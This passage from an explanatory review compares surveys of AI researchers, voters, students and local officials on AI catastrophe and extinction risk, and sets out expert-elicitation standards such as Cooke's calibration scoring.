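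Taken together, the ratings are hard to believe. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10 per cent and the other six at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 - 0.9^18 × 0.95^6, or about 89 per cent. The implied chance is lower because the categories overlap, as the researchers note for some of them. But the monthly panel's median expert gave only a 62 per cent chance of a much less severe disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050. Rating one risk at a time probably led people to give each a sizeable probability. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

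Three rounds also did not fix a poorly designed question, which asked the panel to rate the risk of harm to AI systems themselves on a scale designed for harm to humans. Several panellists said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the researchers left the risk out of their main chart.

### Experts and voters on the same risks

Gruetzemacher, who also led the study of the Intelligence Rising games, surveyed experts and the public with Pilditch and colleagues in October 2023. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), they asked 120 authors from three leading machine learning conferences and 400 registered American voters to rate 18 scenarios, from loss of privacy to extinction, by how likely each was within a decade or two and how much harm it would do.

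Voters rated the risks as more likely than experts did, and the gap was larger for harm. If the model's coefficients are on the usual logit scale, a risk that experts rated 50 out of 100 would average about 58 among voters for likelihood and 66 for impact. Voters also preferred slower development. But the groups broadly agreed that existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones and more damaging if they happened. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. A researcher could therefore use voters to learn roughly how experts rank these risks, but not how high experts rate them.

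The gap between experts and voters is less certain than it looks because the researchers recruited the two groups differently. They emailed 8,000 experts, with "Societal-Scale AI Risks" in the subject line, and 1.5 per cent replied. The voters, from the paid platform Connect, saw only an advertisement for a survey about societal issues. Experts with strong views on AI risk, in either direction, had more reason to reply. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have no information about the whole population of AI experts. Weighting the voter sample to match the electorate also reduced its precision to about that of an unweighted sample of 140. The direction of the gap depends on the question, since the public in the monthly panel was less worried than the experts about a major AI disaster.

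Students' views on AI risk can differ widely from voters'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares three groups' agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in 2023. In March 2026, 93 per cent of the audience at a Harvard book talk agreed before the talk started. The surveys took place years apart, but a researcher using people at Harvard as a stand-in for the public could have found much lower or much higher agreement than among voters, depending on which group they sampled.

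Their study was mainly meant to measure how the talk changed people's minds. The speaker, Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people present, 89 estimated the chance of an AI disaster both before and after the talk.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in estimated risk |
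|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | -4 points |

Familiarity acts here like the moderator in Druckman and Kam's formula. The groups began with similar estimates but responded very differently to the same hour of argument. Comparing only their starting estimates would have made newcomers look like good stand-ins for experts. The evidence is thin because there was no control group, there were only ten experts, and everyone had chosen to attend. Still, it is one of the few direct observations of how people with different knowledge of AI risk respond to the same event.

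### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Surveys of officials can show whether people in government react to AI news as other people do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and the share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

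Support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republicans (from 43 to 68 per cent) but by only 9 among Democrats (from 75 to 84). This difference matters for studies that use students or crowdworkers, who often lean towards one party. With the same changes, support would rise by about 12 points in a stand-in sample that was four fifths Democratic and one fifth Republican, compared with 17 in an evenly divided one. This problem is simple to fix, because party is easy to measure and both parties are easy to recruit. People were not randomly assigned to see the news, so other events that year may also have contributed to the rise.

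Most of the local officials surveyed do not decide AI policy. In the survey, 57 per cent thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make AI-related decisions in the next few years. Asked about making such decisions, 52 per cent felt too poorly informed and 30 per cent felt well enough informed. On some questions, around a quarter answered "don't know". The officials count as an elite sample because they are elected, but many of them may know little more about AI than their voters do. They are weak stand-ins for the people drafting federal rules on frontier models.

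### What careful elicitation requires

A survey counts opinions, while an expert elicitation is a structured attempt to get usable probabilities where data are lacking. Granger Morgan, who has run elicitations on climate change and pollution, set out the standards in *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014). He says researchers should spend months developing and testing the questions, give experts the relevant evidence, warn them about overconfidence, ask for numbers instead of words such as "likely", and record the reasoning. They should choose experts to cover the range of serious views, since the aim is not to poll a profession. Morgan is wary of averaging the judgments of experts who disagree about how the world works, because the average may describe a view that none of them holds.

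By this standard, the lack of a list of AI experts matters less, because an elicitation does not need a random sample. But then its results cannot be reported as the percentage of experts who hold a view, and a median means little if it depends on how many people the researchers invited from each camp.

The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test of the experts in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Along with the real questions, each expert answers calibration questions, whose answers the researcher knows or soon will. The expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for each question. The true answer should fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, above the high value 5 per cent of the time, and below the middle value half the time. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would on average have 1 true answer fall below the low value, 9 between low and middle, 9 between middle and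 high, and 1 above the high value.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. Another with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5, whose ranges missed the truth half the time, scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges to get the expert's weight in the combined answer. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

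None of the surveys of AI researchers described here does this. AI Impacts comes closest to Morgan's advice in one respect, because it tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. But respondents spent about a minute on questions that an elicitation would discuss for an hour, and all their answers count equally. The forecasts of near-term tasks could in principle serve as calibration questions once the answers are known, but each respondent judged only four of the 39 tasks. With four questions, an expert whose ranges missed the truth half the time would still score about 0.25, so the method could hardly distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, and their answers can't be scored against outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for likelihoods but checked expertise only by asking people whether they considered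 themselves experts. The Delphi panel met more of Morgan's conditions, with written reasons, a defined scale and time to reconsider, but its probabilities remain uncalibrated.

The 2022 tournament and the monthly panel come closest to meeting Cooke's test because they score forecasts against real outcomes. But they cannot fully meet it for the risk of an AI catastrophe, because participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions was almost unrelated to their long-run estimates.

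### The case for surveys without calibration

The organizers of these surveys reasonably reply that they are recording what a field believes. Grace writes that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that her survey shows this is false even if the estimates are poor forecasts. She also argues that governments act on guesses about AI anyway, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the same defence of a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The team says the survey's value lies in researchers' present perceptions of risk, not in their ability to predict.

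Beliefs also matter because people act on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed national security practitioners on the grounds that officials who misjudge what AI can do rely on it too much in some areas and too little in others.

This defence works, but surveys still need good sampling and more than one question wording. The London survey, which had a response rate of 4 per cent according to AI Impacts, concluded that existential risk was not most researchers' main worry, while AI Impacts reports a median estimate of at least 5 per cent for that risk. Both can be right, because a person can think that AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as their main worry. Comparing the public's answers to one kind of question with experts' answers to the other would therefore show a large difference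 even if the two groups had identical beliefs.

The defence also limits what a researcher can conclude when stand-ins and experts disagree. If crowdworkers put the risk of extinction at 15 per cent and AI researchers put it at 5 per cent in answer to the same question, the crowdworkers are a poor guide to what the researchers believe. But without calibration, the gap isn't evidence that the crowdworkers, rather than the researchers, are wrong.
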